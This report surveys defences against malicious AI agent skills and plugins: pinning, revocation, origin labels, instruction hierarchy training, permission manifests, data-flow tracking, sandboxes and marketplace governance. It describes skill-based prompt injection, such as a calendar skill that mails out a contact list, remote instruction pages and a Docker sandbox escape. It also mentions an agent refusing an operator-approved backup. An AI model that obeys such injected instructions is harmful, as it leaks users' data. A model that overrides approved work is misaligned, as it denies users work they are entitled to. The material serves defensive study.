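Suwansathit and colleagues found that in April OpenClaw checked neither hashes nor signatures. ClawHub's Skill Cards help people reading a listing, but the agent can't use them to detect an altered file unless ClawHub signs them and OpenClaw checks the signature.

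Pinning a plugin to a specific commit is the best-documented protection for coding agents. Claude Code and Codex now confirm the commit during installation, while Copilot had no reported fix in September. The marketplace decides whether to pin a plugin, and the check doesn't protect plugins whose catalogue entries have no pin. Skills that a user copies straight from a repository may bypass the catalogue.

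Companies can close part of that gap with two Copilot settings. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported in November that administrators can require Copilot's skills to come through plugins. According to GitHub's *cli plugin reference*, users can't override a plugin set by the organisation's policy. Both settings make pins more useful, but an organisation should check whether its version of Copilot verifies the commit before relying on them.

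A plugin distributed through npm can have npm's signatures and attestations, but somebody still has to check them. npm has a separate command for this, and RubyGems checks its older author signatures only when the user applies a trust policy. Users should assume that an agent doesn't verify signatures or attestations by default unless there is evidence that it does.

### Waiting before an update

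Users who pin a version must still decide when to accept a new one. Some organisations wait a fixed number of days, hoping that someone else will discover a malicious release first. This works well when detection is fast. The attacker in Zenity's report also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, so a one-day delay would have avoided both.

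The malicious skills took much longer to catch. The attacker added the malicious guide on 11 July, and the listings came down 22 days later, on 2 August. A one-week delay would not have protected someone who updated soon after it ended. TrojanPony went unreported for about four months. A delay also doesn't protect against changes to a page like the one in AIR's experiment, because changing the page doesn't create a new version of the skill.

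Waiting also delays fixes. Anthropic had a fix for a Claude Code vulnerability in mid-June, but someone who delayed every update by 30 days would have run the vulnerable version until mid-July. Organisations can make an exception for urgent security updates, but attackers can call their own releases urgent. It is probably sensible to update the agent itself quickly and wait longer for skills from unfamiliar publishers, whose updates are rarely urgent.

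### Withdrawing a bad version

Revocation means withdrawing trust from a version, a key or a publisher after someone discovers a problem. The easiest step is to remove the listing. Within 12 hours, Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub had removed the skills and repositories that Zenity reported. Zenity warns that copies may remain in other repositories and catalogues and on users' machines.

Three months after AIR publicly described its experimental skill, for example, Hoppe found the skill's SKILL.md still on GitHub with the same address in it. Whoever controls that address can still change what an agent reads when it uses the skill.

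A marketplace could publish a signed list of the hashes of withdrawn skills, and agents could check it each time they load a skill. This would quickly disable identical installed copies of a known malicious skill, even those under other names. An attacker can get a new hash by changing one character, so the list would do little against near-duplicates like those in ClawHavoc.

Such a list also lets the marketplace's operator switch off software on other people's machines. A false alarm could stop a company's agents in the middle of their work. The agent needs a rule for when it can't download the list. If it keeps running skills, an attacker can protect a malicious one by blocking the download, but if it stops running them, an ordinary network failure disables every skill.

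When an author's stolen key is revoked, users must decide which of its older signatures to trust. If the author knows when the theft happened, and a public log recorded when each signature was made, users can keep versions signed before the theft and reject later ones. Without reliable dates, they may have to reject everything the key signed.

None of this repairs a machine on which the malware has already run. Zenity advises treating such a machine and its agent as compromised, and changing any passwords and keys the malware could have read. The user may also have to remove text that the skill left in the agent's standing instructions, as with devinism's reminders.

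### Banning remote instructions

Since a hash can't cover a page that someone else controls, a marketplace could ban skills that tell the agent to follow instructions from outside the package. This rule would have excluded AIR's skill. Extending it to programs from outside the package would also have excluded many conventional attacks, including most of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

It would also exclude many legitimate skills. Hoppe notes that ordinary skills routinely refer to online documentation. A publisher could include a copy in the skill, but the copy would go out of date, and every correction would need a new version, a new pin and perhaps another review. For a tool that changes weekly, the instructions might be wrong even though they pass the hash check.

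A narrower rule could let skills download a file if its hash is in the manifest. This works for a fixed release of a program, and the agent would refuse the file if anyone changed it. It doesn't work for a documentation page that is supposed to change. For those pages, the marketplace could require that the address belong to the company that makes the tool. That would have caught AIR's substitution, but it wouldn't catch a later compromise of the company's real website.

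Even if a skill only names an unfamiliar tool, the agent can search the web for installation steps and reach a hostile page that no reviewer saw. Marketplaces can't prevent this by restricting what skills contain, so limits on where the agent can connect and what it can install have to apply while it runs.

Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills, which removes the anonymous publisher from the process. This is quite practical for a short set of instructions. It is much harder for a skill that contains specialist knowledge, because the user would need enough of that knowledge to write it.

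## Limiting an installed skill at run time

Some malicious skills will get past review, and a valid signature doesn't make an instruction safe. The remaining controls work while the agent is running. Some label text with its source for the model, and others limit what the agent can do after reading it.

### Origin labels

OpenClaw already puts origin labels on messages that one agent session sends to another, to mark who wrote them. Model providers' interfaces expect the user and the assistant to take turns, so OpenClaw stores these messages as if a user had written them. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, nothing distinguished them from messages the user had typed until a fix in early 2026. An attacker who had influenced one agent, for instance through a skill, could therefore use that agent to give orders to any agent it could message.

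The fix keeps the "user" role but adds a record of the message's origin, which has one of three values:

- `external_user`, for a message from a person
- `inter_session`, for a message from another session
- `internal_system`, for a message from OpenClaw itself

OpenClaw uses this record when it rebuilds a conversation for the model, putting "[Inter-session message]" in front of text from another session. It also uses the record to leave those messages out of the agent's memory of a session, so that an injected order doesn't return later as something the user supposedly said. The model can ignore the label, but OpenClaw's code does the filtering, so the model has no influence over it.

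The paper says outsiders can't forge the record because OpenClaw accepts only these three values. That check wouldn't stop someone from supplying the wrong one, so the software also has to set the value itself.

Suwansathit and colleagues propose labelling every string that enters the context window, including skill files and tool results. The software would then allow or block each tool call according to who wrote the instruction behind it. Labelling the text is fairly easy because the software has a record of which file it has just read, but linking a tool call to the instruction behind it is much harder. The label also has to stay with the text when it is copied. If an agent copies a line from a skill into SOUL.md without the label showing that a third party wrote it, the software will later treat that line as one of the operator's own rules.

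### Why the agent can't treat a skill as data

Suppose a user installs a calendar skill and asks the agent to schedule an hour with Priya next week. The skill contains instructions to find a free hour, look up Priya's address in the user's contacts and email her an invitation. Its last line is an instruction to email the whole contact list to an outside address for "synchronisation". The software labels all of the skill's text as third-party.

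A model that treated third-party text purely as data would ignore the last line, but it would ignore the rest of the skill too.

A malicious skill may contain a few hostile commands among many legitimate ones, which is a problem for defences designed for ordinary prompt injection. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* gives two examples, both of which assume that trusted instructions and untrusted data arrive separately. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the clean instructions over answers that follow injected ones. CaMeL divides the work between a planning model, which issues actions, and a second model, which reads untrusted data. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the skill format does not separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and that nothing ensures the description in a skill's header matches the instructions in its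 body.

A "data only" label makes more sense for the pages a skill tells the agent to fetch. The same paper cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 (12.5%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. An agent could follow the installed file but refuse any instructions in the pages it fetches. This would have protected users from the page that AIR changed, but it would also break legitimate skills that rely on such pages for instructions.

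The label on the skill itself would have to mean something like "follow this as far as the user's task requires", so the model would have to judge where the task ends.

Current products tend to give a skill's text extra authority. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 104 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source agents through which a skill's text could cause harm, such as running an attacker's command. They then removed each skill's header and pasted the rest into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked, including 1 of the 24 in OpenClaw. The others generally failed because the agent took a different route or filled in different values, not because it refused. OpenClaw tells the agent to read and follow a matching skill, and the pasted text lacked that endorsement.

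The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers chose the 104 attacks because they worked as skills, and some would likely have failed on a second attempt in any form.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to prioritize instructions from some sources over others, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following because the hierarchy concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different rank conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and tool results.

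Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that would satisfy the source at rank i. The model works down the ranking:

- If some reply in Bᵢ₋₁ also satisfies source i, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ.
- If none does, then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

In the calendar example, suppose the operator has forbidden the agent to send the contact list outside the company. The skill's last line conflicts with this, so under the rule the model ignores that line but still invites Priya. But if nobody has mentioned the contact list, the last line doesn't conflict with any other instruction, and the rule requires the model to obey it. Many harmful instructions in skills conflict with what the user would want but not with anything the user has said.

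The hierarchy also has no rank for skills. An agent that opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool receives it as a tool result, the lowest rank. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent DB-GPT instead adds a loaded skill to its configured instructions. The same file can therefore have different authority in different products.

Training improves how well models follow the ranking. In OpenAI's experiment, an attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with a rule, tried them on the model in training and revised them. A program then graded the replies. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human attackers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its win rate as a chatbot against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. The tests covered conflicts such as protecting a password or ignoring an order in a tool result, so they don't show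 how the model would treat a malicious skill.

Independent tests suggest that the ranking is still unreliable in many models. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models short conflicting instructions, such as different ways to format a name in code. When the operator's instruction came first, gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model that OpenAI had trained to follow the hierarchy, obeyed it in 75.7% of the conflicts where it followed either instruction. For Qwen3.5-122B, a model of similar size, the figure was 35.0% without extended reasoning and 36.8% with it. Counting replies that followed neither instruction lowers gpt-oss-120b's figure to 51.0%.

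The researchers also gave each instruction an explicit priority number. Even with only two priority levels, every model followed them in fewer than 95% of its usable replies. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned or hinted at a conflict, so a user would seldom learn that the agent had dropped one instruction in favour of another.

The position of an instruction strongly affected whether the models followed it. When two lines in a single message conflicted, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, they followed a policy less often when it was at the start of the system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message, in every configuration. This may be because the models' chat formats place tool descriptions beside the system policy. The instructions were short and artificial, and the leading closed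 models could well do better. Still, an operator should test where a policy works best before relying on it.

Another option is to rewrite the skill before the agent reads it. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) describes a "guardian", a second model that returns a cleaned copy of each file. The guardian can clean a skill whenever the agent opens it, which adds a delay, or clean all the skills before the session starts. During the session, it has no information about the user's task, so it would have to guess whether a calendar skill has a good reason to send out contacts.

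### Permissions for each skill

Software enforces a permission list independently of the model. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a permission as a resource, such as the file system, paired with a level of access, which rises from none to read, write and admin. The software allows an action only if the skill has declared that resource at the required level or a higher one. A skill that hands work to another skill can pass on only permissions it already has. Our calendar skill would declare read access to contacts and write access to email.

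Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, checks a skill before installation. If it finds no violation, a proof guarantees that no operation in the skill's code needs more access than the skill has declared. The proof covers each way of building a program (single operations, sequences, branches and loops). The guarantee holds only for behaviour that the analysis models, and the analysis may miss a command or web address that the code assembles while running. The proof also can't cover actions that the agent chooses after reading the skill's prose.

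A second theorem would cover those actions too, if a run-time system checked every action and gave skills no other source of access. SkillFortify doesn't yet include such a system, which Bhardwaj presents as a design for future work.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a run-time check. Each skill has a manifest that lists its permissions and sets each one to allow, confirm or deny. The manifest can also add limits, such as restricting file access to the project folder. SkillGuard intercepts each tool call, identifies the permission it needs and checks that against the session's policy. For a command, a small agent also reads any scripts involved and infers what they would do. SkillGuard blocked one such script, which would have uploaded the user's document as a supposed backup, because the manifest didn't include permission to send data to the web.

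The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from Skill-Inject, using three coding agents that ran fairly small models. The table gives results without and with SkillGuard.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Change in average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% | +42.3% |
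| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% | +92.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% | −43.0% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% | Mixed |

With SkillGuard, Codex became much safer but completed about a fifth fewer tasks, probably because some manifests left out permissions that legitimate tasks needed. Claude Code got faster because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action, while the other two agents tried again. SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average.

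The software approved every confirmation request for a declared permission, so real users might have stopped more attacks. But the researchers wrote the manifests themselves, using the original harmless skills, whereas a malicious publisher would declare everything the attack needed. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who alters an honest skill after someone else has set its permissions.

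Some attacks also stayed within the permissions listed in an accurate manifest. One altered email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to another address, which needs the same permissions as sending ordinary mail. Another had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which needs only the right to edit it. SkillGuard also checks actions against the policy for the whole session, so a skill that hadn't declared email access could apparently use email if another loaded skill had declared it.

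Finer limits, such as a list of permitted recipients, would help with the email attack. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), the host, which is the system that runs the agent, decides before a task begins who may receive data, what form the data must take and how much the agent may send. A proxy then checks every outgoing connection. The skill's publisher can write anything in the skill but can't change these limits. In the paper's evaluation, the defence succeeds only if it stops the malicious skill's harmful effect and still lets a matching harmless skill do its job, since a system that blocked every skill would pass the first test.

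### Permissions that depend on the task

The right permissions for a skill can also change from one request to the next. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called deep-work, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When asked for a chart, the skill also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the machine and its command history. Sending the report might have been fine if the user had asked to share it.

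SkillScope treats an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. It tests the second condition by running the task again without the action. It then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the action only when a request calls for it.

In a test with 95 skills, SkillScope reduced the number of excessive actions across all tasks from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks, but when the researchers instead deleted the excessive actions, the skills completed only 144. The analysis used about 47,000 tokens per skill, and a marketplace would run it once for each version. SkillScope also found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 real skills (9.6%), though many of these may come from careless publishers rather than attackers.

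This protection still depends partly on the model. When the excessive action comes from the prose in SKILL.md, the new restriction is also prose, and agents sometimes missed it among the surrounding instructions.

### Following private data to the exit

A simple permission list allows both the invitation to Priya and the stolen contact list, because both are emails. Data-flow tracking also checks what each email contains. The software marks data as private when the agent reads it, marks anything derived from that data, and checks for the mark before anything leaves.

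The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes several systems that limit agents at run time. Fides labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and enforces those labels during execution. Agent-Sentry checks whether an untrusted source has influenced the values in a sensitive tool call.

A ban on sending out anything from the user's contacts would also stop the invitation, because Priya's address came from there. A better rule would let the agent use a contact's address to write to that person, but stop it from sending any other contact data to anyone the user hadn't named. The table shows how each control would treat the two emails.

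| Control | Invitation to Priya | Contact list to the outside address |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sent | Sent |
| Origin label | Sent | The model decides, and may send it |
| Permission to read contacts and send email | Sent | Sent |
| The same permissions, with a list of allowed recipients | Sent if the list includes Priya | Blocked |
| Data-flow tracking with the better rule | Sent | Blocked, or held until the user confirms |

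Language models make this tracking difficult. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next. But a model that has read the contact list could repeat parts of it, perhaps reworded, in anything it writes afterwards. A cautious tracker would have to mark all of that text as private, and the agent might soon be unable to send anything.

CaMeL reduces this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the planning model and having a second model read it instead. But a skill can't guide the agent unless the planner reads SKILL.md, which lets the publisher influence the plan. This could still be fairly safe if the operator sets the rules about private data, because those rules would apply even to a plan that an attacker had influenced.

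There is little evidence about how well this works for skills. On a benchmark of 540 skills, Bhardwaj found that information-flow analysis caught nothing that pattern matching had missed. The analysis ran before installation, and half of the skills were malicious examples drawn largely from known attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well tracking data in a running agent would work. It is also unclear how many legitimate tasks such tracking would block.

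### Sandboxes and confirmation

If the calendar skill included a script that searched the user's disk for passwords, a sandbox could block the script's access to those files and to the network. The sandbox would do little to protect the contact list if the agent reached the address book and the mail account through tools outside it.

A sandbox's settings matter as much as the sandbox itself. OpenClaw runs its sandbox in Docker, a program that isolates software in containers. Before a fix in February 2026, OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings to Docker without checking them. Someone who could influence those settings, such as through a malicious plugin, could give the container access to Docker's controls and use them to escape the container. OpenClaw now blocks the container's access to a list of sensitive locations. Deng and colleagues note that users can also turn the sandbox off.

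Software can also ask a person for approval before a consequential action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) suggests basing this requirement on how thoroughly someone has checked the skill. An unverified skill would need approval for every irreversible action, and a verified one only for actions outside its manifest. This would reduce the number of prompts.

A useful prompt for the calendar skill would show that the agent is about to send 412 contacts to an address the user has never written to. The software should take these facts from the tool call rather than from the agent's explanation, which the skill may have influenced. SkillGuard also lets users approve a type of action for the rest of the session, within the permission's original limits.

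These controls work only if the agent's software applies them to every relevant action. Wang and colleagues tested the strictest usable approval settings that needed no person present. Eight of their 11 agents had such settings, and those eight accounted for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. With the settings on, 31 of the 89 attacks still worked. In some cases the agent carried out the action by a route that skipped the policy check, and in others the policy didn't cover that kind of action. Developers can fix both gaps with ordinary engineering.

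### The user who follows the agent's advice

The clearest remaining gap in the run-time controls is the trick yahoofinance used. The calendar skill, for example, could have the agent tell the user that invitations won't work until they install a helper program. A permission list and a data-flow tracker would not block this, because the agent needs no access to contacts or email to say it, and no private data leaves the machine.

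An origin label could help if the user saw it too. The software might show a notice that an installation step came from the publisher of the calendar skill and that nobody had verified it. Tracing a step back to a skill is hard, though, because the agent usually rephrases the skill's instructions and mixes them with other material. The software could instead show the notice whenever an agent that has loaded a third-party skill recommends installing something. But honest skills would also trigger the notice, and users might learn to ignore it.

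A slanted recommendation like money-radar's, which may involve no installation step, wouldn't trigger even that notice. Neither would a skill that leads the agent to write a flaw into a program it is allowed to edit. A label might make the model more careful in both cases, but a permission list wouldn't block either, because neither requires a forbidden action.

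## Who decides what may be listed and installed

Every control described so far depends on someone choosing to use it, and the parties who could do so have quite different powers.

| Who | Main powers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | Refuses or removes listings, bans publishers | Can't withdraw copies that people got elsewhere |
| Agent's maker | Sets the defaults, verifies pins, can make the agent refuse a source | Doesn't know what each user wants from a skill |
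| Organisation using agents | Approves sources, keeps an inventory, stages updates | Has little view of machines it doesn't manage |
| Standards body | Decides what a valid skill must contain | Relies on agents' makers to enforce it |
| Public authority | Publishes advice, restricts use in government, enforces the law | Often acts only once a product is in wide use |

One company may have several of these roles. Anthropic makes Claude Code and also runs a plugin directory for it, so it can build the directory's decisions into the agent, which the operator of an independent index of GitHub repositories can't do.

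### An open marketplace

Anyone can publish on ClawHub, and OpenClaw deals with most problems after a scan or a complaint. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans install commands that run downloaded code without a clear way to review it, and tools that spend money without clear human approval. It also bans publishers from flooding search results with near-identical skills, inflating their download counts or opening new accounts to get around a ban. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites and hundreds of near-duplicates would have broken several of these rules.

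OpenClaw can hide a listing, block its downloads or ban its publisher, and it doesn't promise a warning first when the abuse is obvious. According to staff instructions that Tessl reproduces, moderators can permanently withdraw a single version, and ClawHub then offers a safe remaining version if there is one. Withdrawing one version suits a legitimate skill that someone has hijacked. A ban hides all the publisher's skills at once, which is quicker when one account has uploaded dozens of copies.

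Any signed-in user can report a malicious listing. But OpenClaw tells people who find a security flaw in a skill's own code to contact the publisher, because ClawHub doesn't patch other people's skills. If the publisher has lost interest, the flaw may well remain. The operators of the MCP Registry, an index of tool servers, similarly say they won't remove a server for having security vulnerabilities.

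### A curated directory

Anthropic checks each version of a plugin before it goes live in its plugin directory. The publisher first has to show that they can edit the plugin's GitHub repository, and answer questions about what personal data the plugin reads and where it sends data. A scan then passes the version, fails it or holds it for an Anthropic reviewer. By default, a reviewer must still publish a version that passes. Publishers can appeal a refusal.

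Anthropic can let later versions of a particular plugin go live automatically once they pass the security scan. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but a harmful update that passes the scan reaches users before anyone has read it. If a version fails the scan, later versions wait for a reviewer, and users keep getting the last published version.

Anthropic's policy for its directories explicitly covers skill folders and bans much more than malware. It prohibits hidden or encoded instructions, and skills that direct Claude to fetch instructions on how to behave from outside sources. The second ban should exclude AIR's brand-landingpage. A separate rule requires publishers to verify that they control any web address their software connects to, but it would not have excluded brand-landingpage, because AIR owned the address.

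The same policy excludes software that transfers cryptocurrency, as letssendit did. It also excludes software that serves sponsored content or exists mainly to promote something, which should cover money-radar. Reviewers still have to notice the violation themselves, because a publisher who secretly earns commissions won't disclose them.

Anthropic reviews some of its listings less closely than others. It says that Claude Code's official marketplace contains plugins it has selected and is available from the first session. Users have to add the community marketplace themselves, and its plugins have passed only automated screening. Anthropic tells users to install only plugins they trust, because it "can't verify that they work as intended". Anthropic's *Connector verification* describes a similar split for connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Before a user connects one labeled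 "Community", Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth.

### A private internal catalogue

A company can also choose skills for its own staff. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains how owners of Team and Enterprise accounts set up a marketplace and mark each plugin as required, installed by default, available or not available. An allow list, strictKnownMarketplaces, limits which other marketplaces staff can add. Anthropic's managed settings like this one override a developer's own, so developers can't loosen them. In June, GitHub (2026) released a Copilot setting with the same name in public preview.

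Anthropic's allow list doesn't affect marketplaces that people added before the list existed. It also doesn't cover plugins uploaded as files, which administrators have to block with a different setting. A list deployed only as a file on staff computers covers Claude Code on those computers but not Anthropic's other apps.

A company could stage an update by uploading it under a new name and offering it to a test group first. Required plugins need the most care because staff can't remove them and, in Claude Code, their hooks run on each person's computer, so a bad update would reach everyone.

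The company also needs to know what it has installed. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends recording each skill's source, hash, permissions, owner and last review date. Someone other than the author should review each skill, and the company should remove any skill that no longer has an owner. For one team with fewer than ten skills, Trent considers a simple table in a shared repository enough. Larger organisations may need software that searches staff machines for unregistered skills. Anthropic's inventory page lists skills that employees made for themselves but doesn't show their text, so an administrator can't use it to check them for harmful instructions.

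| | Open marketplace | Curated directory | Private catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ClawHub | Anthropic's plugin directory | A company's own marketplace in Claude |
| Speed | Fast, with automated scans | Slower, since a reviewer publishes each version by default | As fast as the company's own review |
| Who does the reviewing | Scanners, users who report problems, and some staff | Scanners and Anthropic's reviewers | The company's employees |
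| Who bears the harm from a mistake | People who install early, and sometimes outsiders | Users, though fewer malicious skills should reach them | The company, and sometimes its customers |

An organisation with a private catalogue has good reason to review skills carefully, because it suffers most of the harm if it wrongly approves one. It also knows things that a marketplace can't, such as whether the backup server named in a skill is its own. But individuals and small businesses rarely have anyone to review skills, so they depend on the public marketplaces.

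### After a malicious skill gets through

Even a curated directory can leave installed copies behind when it removes a listing. When a publisher delists a plugin from Anthropic's directory, existing users stop getting updates and their copy "may be removed". It can also be hard to find out whom to warn. Liu and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no agent vendor maintained an official registry of all the skills in use.

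A malicious skill often gets no CVE number because it isn't a flaw in a product, so security tools that rely on those numbers will miss it. OpenClaw's *Security* reserves ClawHub's advisories for flaws in ClawHub itself, so companies won't learn about malicious skills from those advisories.

In February 2026, MITRE, which runs a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, examined four OpenClaw incidents (MITRE, 2026). One was a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let an attacker take over a machine after its user clicked a link. Another was a skill that researchers had put on the marketplace as a demonstration, with a hidden prompt that led the agent to run their code. MITRE gave the skill a case-study number, AML.CS0049, but lists no CVE number for it.

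The case study explains the method. To find copies of the skill, defenders need the names and hashes of the malicious files and an inventory to compare them with, because a security tool can't find copies using the case study's number. To mitigate the risk from third-party skills that run with an agent's full privileges, MITRE suggests restricting the permissions of the agent's tools.

Cleaning up takes more than deleting the skill. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a known-good copy rather than restarting it, and including its stored memory in the recovery.

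### Does installing a skill make the user responsible?

OpenClaw treats installation as the user's grant of trust, and it replied to Terra Security on that basis. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* applies the same principle more widely. Its maintainers close prompt injection reports unless the injection also bypasses a policy, a login check or a sandbox. They describe the default of running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". In early 2026, OpenClaw gave an installed plugin the same trust as other code on the machine and did not accept a plugin's malicious behaviour alone as grounds for a security report.

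There are good reasons for this position. People install a skill so that the agent will follow it, and often only they know whether an instruction suits their circumstances. An agent that overrules its user's choices can be useless, as Claude Opus 4.5 was when it refused to run a backup the operator had approved. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, and people don't usually call it a flaw in the operating system when a program they installed deletes their files. If agent makers were responsible for every skill, they would probably allow only the ones they had reviewed, and someone who wrote a skill for three colleagues might need permission to share it. OpenClaw also tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the possible damage, and it doesn't claim that the model will catch bad instructions.

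Critics of this position can reply that the marketplace and the default settings create much of the trust, and that users have no good way to tell whether it is deserved. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* advises people to "Install only content you understand and trust." But a careful reader could have understood every sentence of AIR's skill without realising that the web address was wrong. Most people probably rely on a listing's rank, label and download count instead. In MITRE's investigation, the researchers who made the poisoned skill exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

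A marketplace's operator can see things users can't, such as what else an account has uploaded, and can protect all users by removing a listing. Default settings also matter because someone who has never opened OpenClaw's settings may not know that the agent can run commands without asking. In a case study quoted by Singapore's cybersecurity agency, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) argues that accepting such risks should be a deliberate choice and "not the result of default configurations that were overlooked". IMDA still expects users to be ready to add safeguards themselves.

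OpenClaw's principle is a reasonable way to decide what counts as a bug in its software, and it fits skills that people write themselves or get from a colleague. It is much less convincing for a stranger's skill on a marketplace that OpenClaw runs. OpenClaw knows more about those skills than users do, and it has already taken on some responsibility for vetting them by scanning and labelling them. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for what they choose to install if each listing stated plainly what the skill can send, where it sends it and who can change its instructions later.

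### What public authorities advise

Several national agencies have warned specifically about skills. The Hacker News (2026) reports that China's CNCERT advises people to download skills only from trusted channels and to turn off automatic updates for them. According to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines, Urges IT Experts Only to Use OpenClaw*, Germany's BSI is particularly critical of the open exchange of skills and recommends OpenClaw only for IT professionals. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) quotes IMDA's advice to avoid skills that lack "transparent source code, verifiable provenance, recent maintenance activity", or that ask for more permissions than their purpose requires.

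This advice is hard to follow literally. The skill format doesn't require a provenance record, so a rule against skills without one could exclude most of what the public marketplaces offer. The phrase "trusted channels" also doesn't specify which marketplaces to trust. A company can settle that with an allow list, but an individual has little basis for choosing.

Other guidance covers agents more generally. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), identifies components and integrations as sources of risk. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended limiting permissions to the minimum, requiring human approval for high-impact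 actions and validating third-party tools.

Nearly all of this is advice that organisations can ignore. China has gone further and moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw on office computers in state-run enterprises and government agencies. Such a restriction protects those offices even if their staff can't judge whether a skill is safe, but it also stops them from using helpful skills.

### Standards and legal duties

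The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the skill format, doesn't appear to have adopted any rules on signing or permissions. Its listed workstreams on security practices, identity and trust, and regulation only set out aims. Mandatory signatures would work only if agents refused unsigned skills, which would probably shut out most of the million skills already published.

*From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a common plugin format that its authors govern independently. As of August, they had not proposed it to the foundation, so a signing rule for skills wouldn't automatically cover the plugins that contain them.

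OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, has proposed a *Universal Skill Format v1.0* with fields for the author's signing key and the files a skill may read or write. Anyone can adopt the format, but a declared permission has no effect unless the agent enforces it. OWASP also includes "No Governance" among its ten main risks of skills, and recommends inventories, audits and identity controls.

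Current law may not clearly cover instruction files. Using a skill to steal passwords is presumably a crime in most countries, whether the skill contains code or prose. Everyone else's duties are harder to determine. A court might have to decide whether a page of instructions counts as software, and whether a marketplace that ranks and labels skills is more than a host for other people's text.

For now, contracts assign some of the duties. Anthropic's directory terms require developers to follow its policy, investigate reports of security vulnerabilities with reasonable care, and cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. Anthropic may remove a listing at any time but accepts no obligation to monitor it. These terms are between Anthropic and the developer, and they don't promise compensation to a user whose passwords were stolen. The developer's promise to cover claims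 is also of little use if the developer is an attacker nobody can find.
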